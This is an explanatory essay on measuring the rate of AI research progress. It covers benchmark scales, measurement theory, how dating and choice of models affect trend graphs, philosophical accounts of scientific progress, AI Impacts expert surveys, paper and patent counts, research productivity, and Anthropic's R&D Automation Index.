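# Can the rate of AI research progress be measured, and what would a progress graph show?

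## What would a graph of AI research progress have to show?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers design, train and test computer systems to do tasks that would otherwise take human thought. Much of their work now centres on large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text and code and can then write, calculate, program and operate other software. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest models and replace them every few months. Investors, governments and safety researchers want to know whether these models are improving faster than they used to. The rate of progress matters for safety because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

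People state the rate of AI progress in several ways. Coast FM reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Epoch AI calculated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of model ability grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, found Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. Each claim assumes a graph with time on the horizontal axis and some measure of progress on the vertical axis.

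Other industries have had graphs of their progress, but AI research has no agreed quantity to count. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore saw the density of components on a computer chip doubling roughly every year, as The Star recalls in *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and anyone could check his claim by counting the components.

### Five things that people call progress

Progress is hard to graph partly because the word covers at least five different things. Research effort is the hours scientists and engineers work, the experiments they run and the computing power those experiments use. Research results are what the effort yields, such as a training method that reaches the same quality with less computation, or an explanation of why models fail at some task. Capability is what a finished model can do, as distinct from its score on any one test. Deployment happens when a company releases an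 improved model and customers build it into their work. Effects are the resulting changes outside the laboratory, in output, wages, scientific discovery or harm.

Research effort, capability, deployment and benefit can change at very different rates. The Indian Express reported that in METR's polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while benchmark scores for the company's models were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The first figure is the employees' own estimate of research effort and the second is a measure of capability based on test scores, so there is no reason to expect them to match. Three of the models that METR examined had finished training between July and October 2026 and remained unreleased, so capability had risen before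 deployment. Tools can also be deployed before they bring any benefit. The Star describes a randomised trial of AI coding tools in which METR found that software developers believed the tools made them about 20% faster when they actually worked 19% slower. METR later estimated that the effect had probably become a speedup of about 20%.

Most published graphs plot capability, because there is a record of models' test scores, and the usual terms come from these graphs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) describes FrontierMath as a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, so a model that solves 150 of them scores 50%. The frontier is the set of best models at a given date, and a frontier trend uses only the models that set a record.

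A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones, so nobody can draw a long trend line through both, as Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Benchmarks also fail to separate models at the bottom of the scale, since a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, as Ho and colleagues point out.

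Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double when it grows at a constant percentage rate. A doubling time of seven months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year, and a doubling time of four months means a factor of 8. Doubling time applies only to quantities for which "double" has a meaning, which excludes many of the numbers people attach to things.

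### Order, equal steps and a true zero

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether it was possible to measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed when they published their final report in 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that the disagreement was really about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed classifying scales by the ways one can change all the numbers while the scale still serves its purpose.

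The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a harder mineral scratches a softer one and the numbers run from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond. Any other increasing series of numbers would rank the minerals equally well, so the step from 9 to 10 doesn't show how much harder diamond is than the mineral below it.

An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, adds equal steps. The only changes it allows are a new unit and a new zero, or x′ = ax + b where a is positive. If a room warms from 10 to 20 and then to 40 degrees Celsius, the Fahrenheit readings are 50, 68 and 104. The second rise is twice the first on both thermometers (20 against 10, 36 against 18), so this ratio is a fact about the room. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Similarly, the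 gap between two calendar dates has a definite size, but it makes no sense to call one year a multiple of another.

A ratio scale also has a true zero, so the only change you can make is to the unit, x′ = ax. Length is the standard example. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

Different claims about AI require different kinds of scale. "This model is better than that one" requires only a scale that puts models in order. "Progress was faster this year than last" compares two differences, so it requires a scale with equal intervals. "Twice as capable" also requires a true zero, so someone would have to define what it means to have no capability. "Twice as fast" requires only equal intervals, because it is a ratio of two differences.

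Benchmark scores have a true zero in a sense, since a model that solves 20 problems has solved twice as many as a model that solves 10. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the difficulty lies in getting from the score to the ability people want to know about. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than a pupil who scores 4, but hardly 50% better. The order of the scores carries over to ability, but the distances between them may not. Vaintrob traces this to how people build benchmarks. If a designer packs a test with problems of similar difficulty, a small gain in ability around that level produces a large jump in score. On this view, grab-bag benchmarks can support rough rankings and milestones ("can a model do X yet?") but not claims that progress has sped up or that models are halfway to some goal.

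People make the same mistake with quantities that are themselves sound. The newsletter Understanding AI compared GPT-2, which managed tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, with GPT-5, which managed tasks that take around three hours, and suggested that the later tasks were 5,400 times "harder". That is the correct ratio of the durations, but it doesn't show that difficulty is proportional to duration.

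Statisticians have long disputed how far a variable's scale type should limit the calculations done on it, and *Measurement Theory* records one such exchange from 1993. Stevens himself allowed that psychologists often got fruitful results by averaging numbers that were strictly ordinal. That is a fair defence of using a rough scale to predict something else, because the predictions can be checked. It is a much weaker defence of a claim that progress is accelerating, because that claim is about the intervals between scores. Narens (1981) noted that anyone who assumes a particular scale type implicitly makes empirical assumptions about the variable. Someone who calculates a speed from a graph of scores has therefore assumed something about capability and needs to justify that assumption.

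### One set of scores, several histories

Suppose a laboratory releases one model a year, and three successive models score 10, 20 and 30 on a benchmark. On a graph, progress looks steady. The table below shows the same three models with the vertical axis relabeled.

| Vertical axis | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First gain | Second gain | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, s | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
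| New unit and zero, 5s + 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 2^(s/10) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| √s | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.77 |

The third model beats the second and the second beats the first in every row, but the speed of progress is constant on the original score, doubles under 2^(s/10) and falls by about a quarter under the square root. Either curve could be reasonable, and we can't choose between them from the scores alone. The exponential would be right if every ten points doubled the quantity that the reader cares about, such as the value of the work a model can do. The square root would suit a test whose later problems resemble ones that models have already solved, so that each further point represents a smaller gain.

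The series 2, 4, 8 is also ambiguous. It gains more units each year, but its doubling time is constant at one year, so one person will call it accelerating and another will call it steady exponential growth. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, it is a straight line. A claim about speed therefore has to specify whether it means units per year or percentage growth per year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explicitly takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) before fitting trends, so "faster" there means a shorter doubling time.

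The usual way to state an acceleration is the slope ratio, the rate of improvement after a chosen date divided by the rate before it. For three points it is

r = [(y₃ − y₂) / (t₃ − t₂)] ÷ [(y₂ − y₁) / (t₂ − t₁)].

Replacing every y with ay + b leaves r unchanged, because b cancels in each difference and a cancels when one difference is divided by the other, so the second row of the table has the same ratio as the first. If the scale is instead bent by a function f, the slope of f(s) at any moment is the slope of s multiplied by the steepness of f at that score. The slope ratio is therefore multiplied by the steepness of f late in the series divided by its steepness early on. For 2^(s/10), the steepness doubles with every ten points, which gives the 2.0 in the table.

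Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score fitted from many benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth on this version rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is placed at the release of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The later slope is 1.86 times the earlier one, and that ratio would not change if Anthropic doubled every value on the index or added a thousand to each. But if a point in the later, higher stretch represented only 54% as much capability as a point in the earlier one, capability would have grown at about the same rate throughout, and the whole acceleration would be an effect of the scale.

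Two developers' speeds can still be compared over the same range of scores, even if equal gains in score don't represent equal amounts of progress. If one developer took twelve months to go from a score of 20 to a score of 30, and another took six, the second was twice as fast over that range, however the scores are rescaled. A developer's speed this year can't be compared with its speed last year in this way if this year's gains all lie above last year's, because the two ranges don't overlap.

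### What goes along the bottom

The horizontal axis at least has a unit that nobody disputes, the month. But anyone drawing the graph still has to choose which date to give each model and which models to include, and these choices can change the slope as much as stretching or compressing parts of the vertical axis can.

A model finishes training some time before the public can use it. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months and cuts the wait before release from six months to four and then to two. The releases then fall four months apart. A graph by release date shows progress running one and a half times as fast as a graph by the date training finished, though the researchers have not sped up. Deployment has accelerated, but a reader who takes this for an acceleration of capability has confused two of the five meanings.

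Public graphs such as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cover models that anyone can use, and adding internal models can change the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone could still be interpreted as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. He writes that including internal models rules out this interpretation and raises the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

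However, a graph should not mix the dates when models finish training with the dates when they are released. Suppose one model finishes training in January and is released in May, and its successor finishes in July and stays internal. A graph that uses May for the first and July for the second shows a gap of two months instead of six. Outsiders mostly cannot correct for this because they do not have the dates or the scores. Even METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which relies on access to internal data, was published with a majority of its most informative evidence redacted by Anthropic.

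The graph may also follow one laboratory or the whole field. METR's figure of 1.9 is for Anthropic's models, and it falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Such figures can also differ when a company starts behind and catches up, because its own line will be steep while the frontier of the field moves at its old pace.

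How often companies release models also affects the graph. Lewis imagines a laboratory that either holds back one very strong model until January 2027 or reaches the same model through a hundred small upgrades. On an axis that counts places in the ranking, the single release would look like almost no progress and the hundred upgrades like extremely fast progress. Release frequency distorts index scores less than ranks, but a trend line that weights every release equally is still influenced more by periods with many releases. Epoch AI therefore prepared its data in four ways: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of three companies, the best score available on each day, and straight lines between successive records. Its broad conclusions held under all four, which is good evidence that release frequency alone did not produce the acceleration it found.

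Finally, the horizontal axis need not show time. A laboratory with 100 researchers might gain ten points in one year, then double its staff and gain ten points again the next year. Its progress per year would be steady, but its progress per researcher-year would have halved. Time is the right axis for a government that must have safeguards ready by a certain date, while researcher-years suit an economist studying whether discoveries are getting harder to make. Plotting progress against training compute can help identify the cause of a speedup. If a company's models improved faster only because it was increasing their training compute faster, the curve against time would steepen while the curve against compute kept its slope. According to The Indian Express, METR said it was confident that this was not what had happened at Anthropic.

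## What counts as progress when researchers disagree?

AI researchers have not agreed on what a scale of AI progress should measure. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts, a research project that polls AI researchers about the future of their field, asked respondents how much less progress they would have expected over the previous decade with half as many researchers or half as much funding. It warned that "progress in AI capabilities" was an imprecise concept, so respondents should answer about progress as they naturally conceived of it.

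Philosophers of science have argued about the nature of progress for much longer, and they haven't agreed either. The choice between their accounts matters a lot, because a researcher would count different things under each one.

### What philosophers would count

In *Optimistic realism about scientific progress*, Niiniluoto (2017) defends the view that science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth. Philosophers call this closeness truthlikeness or verisimilitude, and many realist accounts of progress use it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress*. On this view, a false theory can still improve on its predecessor. For example, AI researchers have formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training data, and a formula that is closer to the truth than the last one counts as progress even if both are wrong.

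In the 1970s the philosopher David Miller showed that measures of closeness to the truth depend on the vocabulary used. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicts cold, dry and still, and gets three things wrong. Another predicts cold, rainy and windy, and gets one thing wrong. We could instead describe the weather by three different facts: whether it is hot, whether "hot" and "rainy" are both true or both false, and whether "hot" and "windy" are both true or both false. These facts describe the weather as completely as the first three, but now the first forecaster has one error, about the heat, and the second has three. So even the ranking of the two forecasts depends on which facts we treat as basic.

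*What is Scientific Progress?* (Bird, 2007) argues that progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. *The Noetic Approach* (Dellsén) explains that knowledge in this sense requires at least truth, belief and some justification. A researcher using this definition would count well-supported findings but not hunches, even those that later proved fruitful. *What scientific progress is not* (Rowbottom, 2010) objects that unjustified beliefs can be progressive too, and that false beliefs can promote progress. A count of findings would also need weights, because even a small finding, such as "this model scored 61% on that test", is knowledge.

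Thomas Kuhn saw progress as getting better at solving the puzzles that arise within a shared framework. Larry Laudan developed this into a full account in which a theory gains credit for the number and importance of the problems it solves and loses credit for the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it creates. AI benchmarks are the field's closest equivalent to a count of solved problems, but they usually don't subtract for the problems a model creates. If a model solves more programming tasks than its predecessor but also invents more citations, its programming score rises with no deduction for the citations.

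Dellsén's own view is that progress means enabling understanding. A simplified picture that isn't strictly true can count as progress if it helps people grasp why something happens. In AI, this view would give most weight to research that explains how models work, which barely appears on the usual graphs.

The accounts can place the same piece of progress in different years. In 2015 Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, a technique that greatly speeds up the training of neural networks, and said it worked by stabilising the inputs to each layer. In 2018 Santurkar and colleagues found that this stability had little to do with the technique's success, and proposed a different explanation. Someone who counts solved problems would put nearly all the progress in 2015, when training got faster, while someone who counts understanding would put much of it in 2018, even though the new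 explanation didn't speed up training. Bird could credit both years, since researchers knew in 2015 that the technique worked and learned in 2018 that they had been wrong about why.

All these accounts are about science, so they apply most directly to research results. A company could spend more on training each year and release stronger models while learning very little. A graph of capability would rise throughout, but there would be little progress by Bird's or Dellsén's account. Anyone who plots capability is therefore treating AI mainly as engineering, where success depends on the aim, and AI researchers have several aims.

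### Human abilities, efficient learning and useful work

One aim is to match human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI models on ten equally weighted broad abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and the long-term storage of memories, which it takes from a psychological theory of human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 57%.

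A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But both models score zero on storing long-term memories. Someone who thinks this ability matters as much as the other nine together would give it half the marks. GPT-4 would then score 15% and GPT-5 about 32%, and the line would reach 100% in about 2035. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights for the sake of breadth, which is reasonable, but no test result can show that equal weights are correct.

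In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking account of what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks are from the old. He rejects skill itself as the measure. He argues that a developer can reach almost any level of skill at one task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, so the skill reveals little about intelligence.

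Researchers can also aim for AI that does useful work. AI Impacts built its surveys around "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because the definition includes cost, a machine that matches a human surgeon at a hundred times the price would not meet it, but might meet a definition based on ability alone.

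A result in Go can count as great progress toward one of these aims and little toward another. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. By the standard of human ability, it had reached the top of the game. But AI Impacts' survey noted that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. On those rough figures, the program needed 2,000 times as much practice, so it still fell far short by Chollet's standard. The survey therefore listed a harder milestone, defeating the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. The victory in itself was also worth little as useful work, because hardly anyone earns a living at Go.

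### Asking the experts instead

Perhaps researchers can recognise progress even if nobody can define it. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues say they polled researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) because some aspects of progress are difficult to quantify, and experts' subjective beliefs may fill the gap.

Robin Hanson, an economist who was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried an informal version in 2012. He asked how far a field had come in the last twenty years, as a fraction of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed 5–10% for research on probability, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few colleagues with twenty years' experience roughly agreed. He kept asking experts he met at talks and workshops until 2017, and collected about 15 answers. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie said 20% for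 natural language processing, and Thore Husfeldt said less than 0.5% for explanations that humans can understand. Boi Faltings said that in constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as timetabling, programs had passed human ability before the twenty years began.

Hanson asked people to judge each field as they had conceived of it twenty years earlier. He reasoned that otherwise they could look back and draw the field's boundaries around whatever had gone well. This precaution matters for any measure of progress designed after the fact.

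According to AI Impacts' notes on his views, Hanson preferred this question to asking for dates because dates change when you rephrase the question, and because people are overconfident about things that are abstract and far away. The fraction can be turned into a date by assuming a steady rate. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years, it needs T/f years to cover all of it. An answer in 2012 of 5% over the previous 20 years therefore implies 400 years in total, of which 28 had passed by 2020, leaving 372. The median for Hanson's whole sample in AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* is also 372 years.

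In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers answered nearly the same question, but they didn't need twenty years' experience to take part. The median fell to 36 years from 2020. AI Impacts found that experience explained at least part of the gap. Answers from respondents with less than ten years in their area implied 24 years, compared with 86 for those with at least ten and 142 for those with at least twenty, though only eight people were in the last group. Perhaps most of the progress was recent, and researchers with long careers averaged it with slow early years. Or perhaps newcomers overrate the progress they have seen. We can't tell from the poll which explanation is right. Hanson's experts also worked in areas that the 2016 survey missed, such as knowledge representation.

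A deeper problem with the fraction is that it depends on the scale used to measure progress. The 2016 survey described three levels: where the area was when the respondent joined (A), where it is now (B) and where it would have to be for human-level ability (C). The answer is (B − A) ÷ (C − A), a ratio of two differences, so it requires a scale with equal intervals, as a claim about acceleration does. Suppose A, B and C are 10, 20 and 30 on some test, and the first step took twenty years. The area has covered half the distance and, at the same rate, has twenty years to go. If the quantity that matters doubles with every ten points, the levels become 2, 4 and 8, and the area has covered a third of the distance and has forty years to go. If it grows as the square root of the score, the area has covered 57% and has about fifteen years to go. Each expert has to supply their own scale, and nobody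 knows whether any two used the same one.

Asking only whether progress has sped up may seem safer. AI Impacts asked respondents whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in their research area. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) published the first results. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describe the samples for the later rounds, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the answers from all three rounds.

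| Survey | People who replied | Response rate | Faster in second half | Faster in first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 60% | 17% |

The reply counts are for each whole survey, and only some respondents were asked any given question. Still, there was a clear majority in all three rounds. Grace and colleagues conclude that AI progress accelerated over the respondents' research careers.

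However, the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, according to the survey's preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), so the typical answer compared the last two and a half years with the two and a half before. People may also join and stay in areas that are doing well, which would tilt the answers towards "faster". And since the same majority could be reporting a slight speedup or an enormous one, the fall from 67% to 56% doesn't show that acceleration had weakened by 2022.

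Even the direction of change that respondents report depends on whether they think in absolute gains or percentages. If progress were steadily exponential and most respondents thought in absolute gains, a majority would answer "faster" in every survey.

Bias in who replies seems a smaller problem than the ambiguity, but not a negligible one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin between the 2016 respondents and a random sample of people who had not replied. In 2023, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Katja Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people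 underestimate how robust the survey's methods are because of misunderstandings.

Wording has a much larger effect on the answers. The 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain as a considered opinion about AI, although the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Researchers who were asked how likely HLMI was by given years implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while those who were asked when it would reach given probabilities put the 50% point at 17 years. Individual forecasts for HLMI varied widely, yet 44% of those asked thought they did not disagree much with the typical AI researcher about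 when it would arrive.

Expert judgement is therefore reasonable evidence about direction, especially when specialists report on areas they know well. It doesn't replace a shared definition of progress, because each respondent uses their own and averaging the answers hides the differences.

### Working without an agreed definition

The quickest remedy is to stipulate a definition and print it beside the graph. Hendrycks and colleagues do this, and their score is stronger for it because anyone who dislikes the weights can change them and recalculate the score. Stipulation also makes expert judgement easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's questions include near-term progress on METR's time-horizon benchmark, so later results will show who was right. But a stipulated number can mislead when other people repeat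 it without the definition. The claim that "GPT-5 is 57% of the way to human-level AI" depends partly on the decision to give ten abilities equal weight, which readers could mistake for a discovery about GPT-5 if they don't see the definition.

Tracking milestones separately avoids having to decide how much weight each one deserves. The AI Impacts surveys list tasks such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee, and count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year. Forecasts for such tasks also seem steadier than forecasts for AI in general. Grace and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for 32 tasks moved earlier by one year on average, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier by 13 years. Part of this difference may be because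 distant dates have more room to move.

A list of milestones can show which ones AI has reached and when, which is often all that a regulator or an employer needs. It can't measure the rate of progress, because passing six milestones this year and three last year means the rate doubled only if the milestones are equally far apart, and nobody can check that. A list also goes out of date, since its designers leave out abilities they did not foresee. Adding those abilities afterwards invites the bias that Hanson was trying to avoid, so the best practice is to fix the list in advance and date any additions.

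A stricter policy is to claim progress only where every reasonable measure shows it. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, had won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol. It was the stronger player and, if AI Impacts' figure for the original program is roughly right, it needed about a twentieth of the practice. People who value ability and people who value efficient learning can both call that progress, even if they still disagree about which matters more.

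This policy often leaves models unranked. If one model is better at mathematics and another learns faster from a few examples, neither counts as ahead. The policy is also much better for ranking models than for measuring how fast they improve, since scales that rank every model in the same order can still differ on whether progress is accelerating. Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. Lewis suspects that this happened with the apparent acceleration of 2024, because new tests of reasoning were added to several measures at about the time that models became good at reasoning.

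### The example of temperature

The most ambitious approach is to improve the concept and the instrument together, as physicists did with temperature. Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometers relied on the expansion of a liquid, and their makers assumed that equal expansions meant equal rises in temperature. They could check this assumption for mercury only against other thermometers, which relied on the same kind of assumption. Similarly, AI researchers would need an independent measure of capability to check that equal gains on a benchmark mean equal gains in capability.

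Physicists escaped this circularity in stages. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, and trusted instruments that mostly ranked temperatures in the same order. The instruments proved more consistent than the feeling, so physicists began to use them to correct it. They then looked for fixed points. Boiling water was a poor one because its temperature varied with the vessel and the air dissolved in it. The steam above the water was steadier. In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, while mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures. He could therefore reject mercury as a standard for precise work without any theory of heat. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of an ideal heat engine to define temperature independently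 of any particular substance.

Lewis doubts that AI will follow the same path. People broadly agreed about what was hotter before they had thermometers, but their intuitions about AI differ widely. Early temperature scales differed only by small distortions, because most thermometer liquids expand almost evenly. Measures of AI differ in their basic shape, with an index fitted from benchmarks rising roughly linearly while time horizons have grown exponentially. AI also has few external anchors comparable to freezing and boiling points, and its benchmarks change with the models because designers write them to distinguish between current systems. Thermometry took a long time to develop, and psychologists have studied human intelligence for over a century without reaching an equivalent of the Kelvin scale. Many people in AI think there isn't much time.

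He also gives reasons for hope. Researchers can test an AI model thousands of times without tiring it, reset it between tests and remove parts of it to see what changes, none of which they can do with a person. Some relationships in AI are already regular enough to look like laws, notably the fall in a model's prediction error as training compute grows. That might eventually provide a basis for measuring AI, as the ideal heat engine did for temperature. Better studies of work could also break jobs into elementary actions to serve as units of measurement.

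The doubts seem stronger as a forecast of when AI will get its Kelvin scale, since no theory yet connects prediction error to the abilities people care about. But Regnault's method did not depend on a theory, so researchers could use it now. They could randomly split a large collection of benchmarks in half, build an index from each half, and check whether both indexes give the same slope ratio for the same models. A clear mismatch would show that the claimed acceleration depended on which benchmarks were included. A match would not prove that the intervals are equal, because both indexes could be distorted in the same way.

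## Can the rate be found by counting research work?

People who define progress differently can still agree on counts of papers, patents, staff and lines of code. These counts have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one of them has doubled. But a count of work measures the rate of progress only if we know how the work relates to its results.

### Papers and patents

Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about the field, counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023. It also counted 3,833 AI patents in 2010 and 122,511 in 2023. Publications therefore doubled about every eight years and patents every 2.6 years, so the two most traditional counts give estimates of the field's speed that differ by a factor of three.

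Neither count reflects how important the work is. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, counts the same as a paper nobody cites. The count of papers also falls when a company stops publishing its best methods, even if its research hasn't slowed.

Over longer periods the growth is slower. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that papers and patents had each doubled about every ten years, while computing power had doubled roughly every two. They explain the gap with a production function, the formula economists use to relate what goes into an activity to what comes out:

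Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant occupations, and A covers everything else that affects productivity. The exponent α determines how strongly output responds to computing power. In a competitive industry, it should equal the share of income that goes to equipment rather than staff. American research organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on pay, so Douglas and Verstyuk set α at 0.20. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade, which alone would only double output, because 32^0.20 = 2.

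The derivation is appealing because α comes from payroll data and not from the papers and patents the formula is supposed to explain. But the five-to-one ratio leaves out growth in the workforce. If the number of researchers also doubled over the decade, the formula would give about 3.5 times the output (2 × 2^0.8), unless A fell. Douglas and Verstyuk include the workforce when they compare the formula with the historical record, and the formula fits fairly well. This is only modest evidence, since two series that both grow exponentially tend to fit each other whether or not one causes the other.

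The formula does less well on recent data. Since 2012 patents have grown much faster than their long-run rate. So has an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets, which doubles every 2.5 to 3 years. Their calculation holds AI's share of all computing constant, but they suspect it has risen. Sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, were equivalent to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Earlier research had found that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every six months over the same period. With α at 0.20, that rate implies that output doubles every 30 months, which matches the faster measures but not the count of papers.

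Douglas and Verstyuk also note that the "AI winters", periods such as 1974–1980 when funding and confidence collapsed, don't stand out in their framework. Their data before 2000 have only one point per decade, so a six-year slump could easily fall between points. Researchers may also have kept publishing at the usual rate while they were stuck, and a count of papers can't distinguish between these explanations.

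### Results per researcher

Economists have a standard way to relate research effort to its results. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb define it as

research productivity = growth rate of the result ÷ number of researchers.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew roughly 35% a year, from the early 1970s to 2014. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing the semiconductor industry's research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, and this estimate rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. The industry therefore needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up the same percentage growth, which means research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year. Chip density grew too steadily to reveal this decline,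 and counting researchers alone would wrongly suggest that progress had become 18 times as fast.

The result depends on measuring growth as a percentage. Over those 43 years, doubling every two years multiplied the number of components on a chip by about three million. Productivity rose about 165,000-fold if it is measured as components added per researcher each year. Bloom and colleagues had good reason to use percentages because they were testing theories of economic growth in which a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. An AI researcher who borrows the method needs a separate reason to use percentages.

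Calculating research productivity also requires a measure of results to divide by the number of researchers, and for AI that measure is in dispute. Suppose an index of model ability rises from 150 to 165 in a year, which is growth of 10%. If the index has no true zero, its designers could subtract 100 from every value, and the same year would show growth from 50 to 65, or 30%. We could still calculate points gained per researcher and compare years, provided the index's intervals are equal. So we can use this method to find out whether research is getting harder only once we have a measure of progress.

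Research work, the denominator of research productivity, is also becoming harder to count. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. If an agent-hour counts as much as a human hour, the total was seven times the employees' hours. If only people count, the agents are tools, like faster computers. The same progress would then give two values of research productivity, one seven times the other. Neither extreme is reasonable, and nobody knows how many agent-hours should count as one researcher-hour.

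### The share of research that AI does

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research and development (R&D) its Claude models carry out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the resulting R&D Automation Index alongside figures on the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. Anthropic built the index from records of its internal work, including documents and Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels.

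Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale. At AL0, AI is not involved in a task. At AL3, or "collaborates", it can do large portions of the task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, work out what to do, then build, test and deploy a solution with no human involved. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

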